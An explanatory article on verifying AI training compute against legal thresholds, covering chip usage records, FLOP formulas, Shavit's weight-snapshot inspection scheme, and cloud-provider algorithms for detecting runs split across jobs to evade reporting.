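# Adding up AI chip usage records to estimate the total compute of a training run

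## What a chip can record and how a training run's total is calculated

Several laws impose duties once an AI model's training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and California has one at 10^26. No single chip gets near either figure in its working life, so a regulator or treaty inspector (the verifier) who checks a model against a threshold has to add up the work of thousands of chips. The addition is easy, but the verifier must first determine which chips, and which hours of their work, went into the model. This step, called attribution, is usually difficult.

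AI chips are processors built to carry out very many of these operations at once, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts the peak rate of one common training chip, Nvidia's H100, close to 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) when it works with 16-bit numbers. FLOP/s, which is a rate, is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total that most of the laws are concerned with. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; the rate is then the car's speed.

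### How one model trains on thousands of chips

A model can be treated here as a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the chips pass a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, calculate which way to adjust each weight, and adjust it. A training run is all the computation that produces one model's weights, although laws and researchers differ on whether that includes steps such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

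Developers split this work among chips in two ways, which they usually combine. They can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and feed each copy different text. The groups then pool their proposed changes, so that all copies make the same update and stay identical. Developers can also divide a single copy over several chips, giving each chip some of the layers or a slice of every layer. They have to do this when a model is too large to fit on one chip. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A cluster of 10,000 chips that combines both methods might hold a hundred copies of a model, with each copy spread over a hundred chips.

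All of this requires constant traffic between chips, so developers like to keep a run inside one building with very fast links. Low-communication training methods, in which distant groups of chips exchange updates only rarely, make this less necessary. Each chip holds only a fragment of the model and does repetitive arithmetic on it, so a verifier has to combine records from many chips to calculate the run's total compute.

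### What goes into a chip record

A minimal chip record needs these fields:

- the identity of the chip, such as a serial number or a cryptographic key that the manufacturer fused into it;
- the interval, with a start and an end time;
- the work done in that interval, either as a count of operations or as a share of the chip's peak rate;
- possibly a job identifier, the label that a cluster's scheduling software gives to one submitted piece of work.

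Existing chips already have much of the hardware needed for usage records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI chips, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw and traffic to other chips. It also has keys fused in during manufacture, which could serve as the identity field in a usage record.

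Scheduling software outside the chip assigns a job identifier each time somebody submits work to the cluster, so one training run may have many identifiers. Without an identifier, a record shows how many operations a particular chip performed between two times, but not what they were for.

More counters would not show which model a chip is training. A chip receives blocks of numbers and instructions to multiply and add them. If two teams train models of the same design on different text, their chips execute nearly the same instructions at nearly the same rate, so the counters record nearly the same values. Patterns of activity do reveal the kind of work. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and memory traffic, though nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work.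 Even a perfect classifier of this kind would detect training without identifying the model. Erben and colleagues describe the same limit in compute accounting. Hardware measurements capture every operation, whatever the technique, and therefore cannot separate operations by purpose.

A richer record could include some trace of the model itself. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips periodically save a weight snapshot, meaning a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of the part of the model then in the chip's memory. A verifier could compare this snapshot with a developer's account of the run. The minimal record includes no trace of the model, so any link between the two has to come from the scheduler, the developer or the company that owns the machines.

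### The formula

Once the verifier knows which records belong to the run, the total is a sum:

**total FLOP = sum over all chips of (peak rate × utilisation × time)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the work uses. It stays well below 100% in training because chips wait for data from memory and for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

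Take a run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 60 days. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Each chip contributes about 2.1 × 10^21 operations. The whole cluster reaches 10^25 operations on day 29, a total that would take one of its chips nearly 800 years alone.

Chip count and running time can be established fairly reliably. Utilisation is less certain, and the total is proportional to it. The same cluster over the same 60 days performs 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 3.1 × 10^25 at 60%, so the verifier needs to know where the utilisation figure came from. Developers usually publish model FLOP utilisation, which is the text a cluster processes per second divided by the most it could process given the model's design. Calculating it requires knowing the design, so the figure has to come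 from the developer. The "GPU utilisation" on common monitoring dashboards instead measures the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, and it can be close to 100% in a run whose true utilisation is 40%. Using that number in the formula would inflate the example's total to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A chip that counts its own operations avoids the problem, since the count replaces the product of peak rate, utilisation and time. The count will tend to be somewhat higher than the developer's figure because it includes work that model FLOP utilisation leaves out, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

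A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, and halving the number of bits typically doubles it. A verifier who applied the 8-bit peak to a 16-bit run, still assuming 40% utilization, would get 4.1 × 10^25 operations instead of 2.1 × 10^25. When models with different formats share a chip and their work can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, while accepting that this may overstate the total.

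### Averages or individual records

Erben and colleagues' formula uses a single figure each for the number of chips, the peak rate, the duration and the utilisation. It gives the same answer as the chip-by-chip sum as long as the figures are proper averages. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips drop out halfway through the 60 days, the average number at work is 9,500, and the total falls by 5%, to just under 2.0 × 10^25.

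They favour averages because submitting individual logs would be "unwieldy" for a cluster of 100,000 chips, where some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Even the smaller example would produce 14.4 million records if each chip generated one an hour. They suggest that regulators consider accepting average participation, average utilisation and total runtime.

An average is enough for a regulator who already accepts that these chips, and only these, worked on the run. It is much less useful when that is in doubt, because it doesn't identify individual chips. A verifier therefore can't check whether some chip-hours were also counted in another model's total or left out of every total. Attributing chip-hours to a run requires individual records to be kept somewhere, even if only a sample is ever checked.

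### A check from the model's side

A second method calculates the total without chip data. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a model takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections to the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly 6 × number of weights × number of tokens. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

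For Llama 3.1 405B, this rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s. By the chip formula, they would take about 67 days at 40% utilisation to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a plausible length for such a run. Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually differ by no more than a factor of two. They call both methods approximations and suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. With a gap that large, a model that one method puts at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could be over a 10^25 threshold by the other.

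On balance they recommend the chip-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not require a developer to reveal a model's design or the size of its training data. They would still ask for both estimates, because under-reporting is harder when two figures have to match.

### The lines that make the total matter

The EU's AI Act has the strictest of the general thresholds now in law. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or produce images from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report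 serious incidents. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold, so the total matters before the run ends.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach these duties. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says its most significant change was to delay the rules on high-risk AI systems. The 10^25 figure appears not to have changed during the year.

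California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the law as requiring transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. US Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for its reporting requirement from October 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also set a threshold for clusters with fast networking, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s. The example cluster's peak of 10^19 FLOP/s is a tenth of that rate.

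The example run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold of 10^25 and a fifth of California's. Its recorded total would stay above the EU threshold if a third of its chip-hours were missing from the records or attributed to another model. If a little over half were missing, the recorded total would fall below the threshold even though the run's actual compute was above it.

### Whether anyone collects chip records for this

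No regulator is known to estimate a training run's compute by adding up chip usage records. Erben and colleagues looked at Shavit's scheme, which combines logs kept on the chip, regular inspection of those logs and tracking of chips through the supply chain. They thought it could be highly effective if implemented in full, but wrote in 2025 that the required technology "is not available yet". Ansari's survey, dated April 2026, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

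The H100's counters were designed for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering when the chip's owner wants to falsify the count. He says metering that a regulator could rely on still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years.

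Compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, already log which chips a customer had, for how many hours, in what network arrangement, and how much power the chips drew. They use these logs for billing and performance monitoring. The logs come close to the minimal chip record, but each provider holds only its own, and the logs do not cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

### Where the views part

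The main dispute is over who should attribute computation to training runs. Under one proposal, developers would declare each run and a verifier would test the declaration against a sample of chips. Under a rival proposal, compute providers and regulators would attribute the computation by linking jobs across customers and companies. Sceptics of both would stop assigning computation to runs and instead count chips or regulate companies as a whole.

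How well each of these holds up depends on narrower questions. People disagree about which computation belongs to a run, especially when one piece of work serves several models. It is unclear how often records can be joined, because jobs crash and restart under new identifiers, and tenants (customers or teams on the same hardware) share chips. A run may also be spread over months, accounts, owners or sites, in which case the verifier needs some signal that the pieces belong together. Some chips do work that reaches no record the verifier can read, so it is unclear how much the verifier can prove from a sum over the remaining chips.

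## The case for having developers declare runs and checking chips against the declaration

A developer knows which jobs went into a model because its staff submitted them, while a verifier with only chip records must infer this from identifiers, times and rates. Supporters of declaration therefore want the developer to state which jobs made up each run, and the verifier to check that statement against chip records. A developer may have good reason to understate a run that brings legal duties or breaks a treaty, so the approach depends on how well the check detects false declarations. The possible checks range from one that needs only documents to one that needs new chip firmware, stored evidence from every run and inspectors who examine chips.

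### Comparing two estimates from the same developer

Erben and colleagues propose a version for the EU that relies on documents. The developer would report both a chip-based and a model-based estimate of a run's total compute, and keep documents ready that show the cluster used in each phase, the utilisation achieved, the duration, the model's design and the assumptions behind each estimate. For the final figure, they recommend the harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the lower of two numbers. If one method gave 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other gave 1.6 × 10^25, the final figure would be about 1.07 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

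The regulator then compares the two estimates. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, though in a comparison of 23 pairs they differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also ask for the inputs behind each figure, or work out a third estimate from the run's electricity use. Erben and colleagues consider all this highly feasible because the AI Act already allows the regulator to request the documents.

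Tenfold is a wide margin for a rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer of the example run truthfully reported 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP based on the model's size and data, but falsely reported 0.6 × 10^25 based on chip usage. The harmonic mean would be about 0.93 × 10^25, below the EU threshold, yet the two estimates would differ by a factor of only 3.5. A regulator might ask about the difference but could not treat it as proof of a false report.

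A more basic problem is that the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. If it understates its chip-hours and its training data in the same proportion, the two totals still agree and the comparison does not reveal the understatement. Erben and colleagues accept that their method cannot detect fraudulent reports of this kind, and that a direct check would need access to the hardware. They suggest getting outside evidence from employees who report violations and from the model's own test results. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation, but would not prove that the developer underreported, since better data or a more efficient training method could also explain the result.

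### What the chips would add

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that uses evidence the developer does not write. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Shavit assumes that a developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply. The system therefore has to make detection likely, which is easier than making violations impossible. The system works in four steps.

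1. **Random weight snapshots.** At random moments, firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. On a fixed schedule, the developer could put other weights in memory beforehand.
2. **Fingerprints.** The firmware calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data will match. It keeps this code in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the copy itself and must produce it on request. An altered copy would not match the code.
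3. **A training transcript.** For each run, the developer stores the settings and random seed, the training data in the order of use, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the whole model. It gives the verifier fingerprints of this material and states which transcript explains each snapshot.
4. **Physical inspection.** The verifier picks chips at random from a list of everything the developer owns, which presupposes tracking of chip sales. An inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering. The inspector can visit the data centre, or the developer can send the chips to a neutral site.

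The last step is needed because hardware security specialists generally expect a chip's protections to fail against an owner with unlimited physical access. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection. Since the verifier only has to catch one chip from each large run, it can limit itself to examining a small sample closely.

### Why one snapshot can expose a whole run

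In the earlier example of a model spread over a hundred chips, a snapshot from one chip holds about a hundredth of the weights. Even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, that fragment could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values. The values actually in memory follow almost inevitably from one set of starting weights, one set of settings and one sequence of training data.

The developer must therefore explain the fragment by producing a transcript of the run that made it. The transcript describes the whole model and all the training up to that point, including the work of every other chip. The verifier can use it to calculate the run's compute and to check compliance with rules about training data or test results. If the developer has no acceptable transcript for a snapshot, the verifier has a reason to investigate.

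To get the same assurance by adding up usage records, a verifier would need nearly complete records. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this approach compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A data centre operator keeps a registry of its workloads, has them verified, and argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A developer's 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and a run of 10^25 FLOP is only 0.8% of that. The operator would have to verify more than 99% of the fleet's work to rule out one such run.

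Honest records may not match the declaration exactly. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recalculated intermediate results to save memory. A verifier could not tell that surplus from undeclared work using the totals alone. Random inspection avoids this problem because nobody has to account for every operation, and the verifier only needs to find one snapshot that is inconsistent with the declared runs.

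### How many chips the verifier has to inspect

Shavit gives a formula for the size of the sample, his Equation 1:

**s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)**

The symbols are:

- s, the number of chips to inspect in each round;
- p, the probability of detection that the verifier wants;
- H, the amount of compute, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large;
- a, the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day at its peak rate;
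- T, the length of the run in days;
- C, the number of chips the developer owns;
- f, the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day;
- Tm, the number of days between inspection rounds;
- e, the mathematical constant 2.718….

The formula follows from q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. A run of H FLOP over T days needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, so a chip picked at random has a chance of H ÷ (a × T × C) of having worked on it. The chip must also have taken a snapshot, and if snapshots happen at random times, the chance of at least one in Tm days is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying these two chances gives q. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the part of the formula in square brackets. The last factor spreads those inspections over the rounds during the run.

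Take a developer with 100,000 H100s and a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. At its peak rate an H100 performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. The rest of the calculation is short:

- A random chip has a 0.314% chance of having worked on the run.
- At one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a chip took at least one in 30 days is 95%.
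- One inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of 0.298%.
- For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections.
- Spread over a year of 30-day rounds, this is about 63 chips a month.

The developer would have to present less than 1% of its chips each year. Shavit's table lists how many inspections other fleets and runs would need each year, again for a 90% chance of detection. GPT-3 and PaLM are earlier language models from OpenAI and Google.

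| Compute of the run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the size of the fleet and falls as the run gets larger. Looking for a run of GPT-3's size in a fleet of 100,000 chips would take 24,300 inspections a year, which is impractical. Faster chips also raise the number, because the same run needs fewer of them.

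The right-hand column matters for treaties, where several owners might pool their chips and the verifier would have to sample the world's whole stock. Shavit estimates that for a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate doesn't include the staff needed to test transcripts.

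The pace of the run makes little difference to the chance of detection. If the developer finished the same run in 30 days, it would need about 3,800 chips, and the verifier would still have to inspect about 62 in that month's round. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for up to a hundred times as long lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, and proves that using more chips for a shorter time never lowers it. His assumption that every chip works at its peak rate is conservative, because at 40% utilisation the year-long run would need 785 chips instead of 314, and the same 771 inspections would detect it with a probability above 99%.

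Snapshots slow training down. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 took a snapshot every ten days, there would be 1,000 interruptions a day, or about one every 86 seconds. The chips work in step, so all of them may have to wait while one takes its snapshot. Shavit would take snapshots only as often as reliable detection requires.

### Why the guarantee begins at twice the threshold

A snapshot is evidence of a violation only if it was taken after the run reached H FLOP, since the developer could have stopped before then. A run that ends just above H leaves hardly any time for such a snapshot. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. The second half of such a run contains at least H FLOP of training, and any snapshot from it shows a model already over the limit. The H in the formula stands for this second half.

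With H at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the guarantee starts at about 2 × 10^25, so it only just covers the example run of 2.1 × 10^25. A verifier who wants the guarantee to start at 10^25 has to halve H and treat runs as large from about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which doubles the number of inspections to about 1,540 a year. Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than twice the limit may not matter much, because a model's error falls only slowly as compute grows. This is reasonable for a treaty on dangerous capabilities but less satisfactory for the EU's rule, which places the same duties on a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as on one trained with three times as much.

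### Telling a true transcript from a false one

The snapshots are of little use unless the verifier can tell whether the accompanying transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the run itself, and the developer would not want to hand over its data and weights. Shavit proposes testing short segments in a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The developer loads the material, and the cluster checks that it matches the fingerprints supplied earlier. The cluster then repeats a set number of training steps from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint, and the verifier learns only whether the transcript passed.

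Two repetitions of the same training, with the same data and settings, gradually drift apart because tiny variations in the hardware accumulate. The cluster would therefore accept a result within a small distance of the stored checkpoint, and that distance would depend on the noise and the number of steps. Checking short segments limits the drift, but any allowance for noise also makes it easier for a false transcript to pass.

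The method comes from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 technique for proving who trained a model. Later researchers constructed false transcripts that passed its original checks. Proof-of-Learning is meant to stop outsiders who have only the finished model and an unordered copy of the data. Shavit's version has to stop the developer, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute to create a false one than the run itself used.

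He calls the missing technique Proof-of-Training-Transcript. His definition requires it to accept true transcripts with high probability and finish within a set time. Nobody should be able to make a substantially different transcript that passes without spending more than some large, specified amount of computing time. He offers no protocol that meets the definition and leaves the problem to future research. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because even with good firmware and thorough inspections, the verifier would have snapshots it couldn't reliably interpret.

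Verification would be easier if rules required developers to start every run from random weights generated from a short seed, and to log a fingerprint of their settings and data before training begins. The seed would let a verifier confirm that the run began from scratch and did not continue an earlier one. Logging the fingerprint early would make it much harder to prepare a false transcript that leads to the weights in a later snapshot, because nobody knows those weights yet.

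It is unclear how to apply the second rule to reinforcement learning, where a model may learn from its own attempts, so the training data do not exist in advance. Reinforcement learning is no longer a minor part of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 20% of its compute after the initial training, to improve its reasoning. Here the verifier would have to rely more on other tests. It could keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does with some of its detection methods, so that a developer must commit to a transcript without knowing how the verifier will test it.

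The developer also needs transcripts for its small runs, because without them a verifier can't tell whether a fragment came from a small model or a large one. Checkpoints of a large model can take up terabytes each, and the developer has to keep them until the verifier has finished. Shavit expects the costs of storage, snapshots and re-running to grow in line with a developer's total compute, and notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead far more easily than a 20% overhead.

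### Chips that do other work

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no model weights to capture. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model or running an exempt program. The classifiers in Ansari's survey might help, if they prove reliable against users who disguise their work. Running a finished model for customers is easier to verify, because the verifier can match the weights in memory to a model it already knows.

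Until somebody solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging firmware. He would also like to exempt education and small research projects, for which compliance would cost too much. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. Exempting a tenth of a fleet of 100,000 chips would leave 10,000 unmonitored, as many as in the example cluster, which performed 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. An exemption that large would defeat the purpose of the logging unless something stopped the exempt chips from working together. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between them, but leaves open how an inspector could later check the wiring.

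### How much of this exists

Chips must refuse any firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, and manufacturers must sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory. One possible solution is to log the program with the snapshot, so the verifier can work out afterwards where the weights were.

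Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the technology is not available yet, and their conclusion applies to this whole combination. Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates for its parts, assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to evade them. They rate a registry of training transcripts and the rule on random starting weights as highly feasible within a year. They rate the remaining parts as having medium feasibility, and estimate one to five years of development for weight snapshots on chips, one to three for Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and one to six for a data centre that both sides trust.

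The estimate for the proof deserves the most caution. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to know that a given transcript is the only one that could have produced the observed weights. Firmware is an engineering task that chipmakers could complete with enough money and time, but the proof may have no full solution. A partial solution could still deter a developer who has a lot to lose from being caught.

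Scher and Thiergart also point out that access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors could read a developer's code to confirm that no large run is taking place. This is not especially difficult, but it exposes some of the developer's most valuable secrets. A regulator dealing with companies under its own laws also faces a weaker opponent than the states they have in mind. It could require transcripts and re-run a few segments even before chips can take snapshots. This would make a declared total much harder to falsify, but it would not reveal an undeclared run without evidence from the chips.

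## The case for having compute providers and regulators link the jobs

Compute providers log every customer's machines and hours for billing, so they have records of a run on rented chips even if the developer doesn't declare it. Supporters of linking want providers and regulators to calculate a run's total compute from these logs, without relying on the developer to say which jobs belong together.

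Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have a role like the one banks have under money-laundering rules. Providers would keep records, check who their customers are and what they are doing, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

### What a compute provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers, large and small. They sort the data into five levels:

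| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Machine | Use of the chips' processing cores and memory bandwidth | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
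| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Billing data is the hardest to falsify but the least informative about what the chips were doing. The customer's code and data would show this conclusively, but providers don't normally look at them, and customers would object if they did. Heim and colleagues therefore rely on the three levels in between, which show how much work a job involved and something about its pattern.

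### Why a customer's total is only an upper bound

A provider can apply the chip formula to a customer's bills, using either an assumed utilisation or measurements such as readings of how busy the chips' cores were.

Suppose a customer rents the example cluster, whose 10,000 chips perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days. The customer could use all of that compute to train one model, split it equally among three models at 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP each, or spend the 60 days running a finished model for its users. The bill would be the same in each case. Better measurements would correct the utilisation figure but not distinguish these cases, so Heim and colleagues treat both estimates as upper bounds on any single run.

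An upper bound on compute can still rule out a large training run by a customer. In 60 days, 500 H100s can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, or 5.2 × 10^24 in 8-bit numbers. A customer with only those chips can't have completed a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time, however it used them.

For larger customers, the verifier has to find out what kind of work each job did and which jobs belong together. Network records help link the jobs. Machines with no connection between them can't take part in the same parallel job, while heavy traffic between machines suggests they are working on the same one. To identify the kind of work, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers list the hardware set-ups capable of frontier training, collect examples of known jobs on each, and use those examples to set limits or train a classifier. A provider would then compare the classifier's result with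 the customer's description and look into doubtful cases.

They think a single provider could detect a run spread over its own data centres relatively easily. Combining data from several providers is much harder, and they leave that to further research.

### Five assumptions and three kinds of structuring

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, take up that problem. (Tim Fist co-wrote both papers.) Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing work so that no recorded piece reaches a reporting threshold. Their method rests on five assumptions:

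1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
2. These companies can record the main measurements of each job, including hardware, duration, energy use and network traffic, without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, using codes in place of legal names.
5. A developer wants its new model within about 18 months. Training typically takes about 100 days.

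The method is meant to slow secret training down, not to make it impossible. Seferis and Fist regard the result as "effectively safe" if the method forces a developer to take three years or more, because the state of the art will have moved on by then.

Assumption 4 is the riskiest. Seferis and Fist say that such reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would need to coordinate.

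They distinguish three kinds of structuring. In a sequential split, each job starts from the previous job's final weights. In a parallel split, jobs in different accounts or at different providers run at the same time and exchange updates. Masking makes a job look less like the training of a large model.

### Algorithm 1: sorting the jobs

Algorithm 1 labels each job "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer declares that a job is training, the algorithm accepts this. Otherwise it compares the job with three limits:

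- C, the total number of operations;
- R, the rate in operations per second;
- B, the bandwidth between machines.

A job counts as training if it reaches all three limits, potentially training if it reaches one or two, and non-training if it reaches none.

C has to be far below the legal threshold because several jobs may add up to one run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26. The same ratio gives 10^23 for the EU's threshold of 10^25. R should be low enough that a developer who stays under it needs three or four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10^25 FLOP in three years takes about 1.06 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the output of about 264 H100s at 40% utilisation. B should match the bandwidth of the best connections between chips.

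Seferis and Fist claim that this rough sorting is good enough because a developer can mask a training job only by adding fake work, which never reduces the compute, rate or bandwidth the training needs. The argument is sound for total compute. A developer can lower the rate by training more slowly, though assumption 5 limits how much they would slow down. Bandwidth is less reliable, since low-communication training needs less of it.

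### Algorithm 2: adding them up

Algorithm 2 takes one customer's current and planned jobs, and leaves out those that Algorithm 1 labelled "non-training". For every interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, it calculates three kinds of sum:

- over jobs that follow one another;
- over jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D;
- over combinations of both.

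After each sum, the algorithm compares the total with the legal threshold and the average rate with R. It marks the customer "to-be-inspected" if either reaches its limit, and "benign" otherwise. To set D, Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

Algorithm 2 outputs a label for the customer. It doesn't estimate how much compute went into any model, so a verifier who wants a run's total needs further steps to get it.

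### A ledger of five jobs

A hypothetical customer with five jobs illustrates what the sums can do. The customer has declared nothing, and the verifier can't see the column listing what each job actually did.

| Job | Days | FLOP | What it really did | Algorithm 1's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–30 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Trained model X | Training |
| 2 | 31–60 | 4.5 × 10^24 | Continued training X | Training |
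| 3 | 31–60 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Trained X at another site, exchanging updates with job 2 | Training |
| 4 | 61–90 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Ran an older, finished model for users | Potentially training |
| 5 | 61–90 | 0.05 × 10^24 | Made small adjustments to X | Non-training |

Job 4 counts as potential training because it exceeds the limits on total operations and rate, even though the connections between its machines are slower than B. Job 5 is below all three limits.

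No single job or pair of jobs reaches 10^25 FLOP. The largest pair, jobs 2 and 4, comes to 9.5 × 10^24. Some larger combinations do cross the threshold:

| Jobs added | Kind of sum | Total FLOP | At least 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | Sequential | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| 1 + 2 + 4 | Sequential | 13.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 1 + 3 + 4 | Sequential | 12.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 2 + 3 | Parallel | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
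| 1 + 2 + 3 | Both | 11.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 2 + 3 + 4 | Both | 12.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 | Both | 16.5 × 10^24 | Yes |

Using only the totals, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection as soon as it finds a sequential sum above the threshold. The label is correct, because training X took more than 10^25 FLOP. But both sequential sums above the threshold wrongly include job 4, and each leaves out part of X's training. The correct combination, jobs 1, 2 and 3, appears only in the last kind of sum, and the algorithm stops before computing it.

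Without job 3, X would have taken only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The algorithm would still mark the customer, because it would still add job 4 to jobs 1 and 2. The sequential check cannot exclude job 4, since it tests only whether a customer's jobs overlap in time.

### The rate limit does most of the work

If R were set as Seferis and Fist suggest, the algorithm wouldn't need any of these sums. Job 1 averages 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than ten times R, so it would trigger an inspection on its own.

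The same holds for any sequential split, because the average rate of a series of jobs can't exceed the rate of its fastest job. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the combined rate that it couldn't learn from each job separately. Any set of jobs that reaches 10^25 FLOP in under three years must average more than R, so checking totals matters only for work that takes longer than three years.

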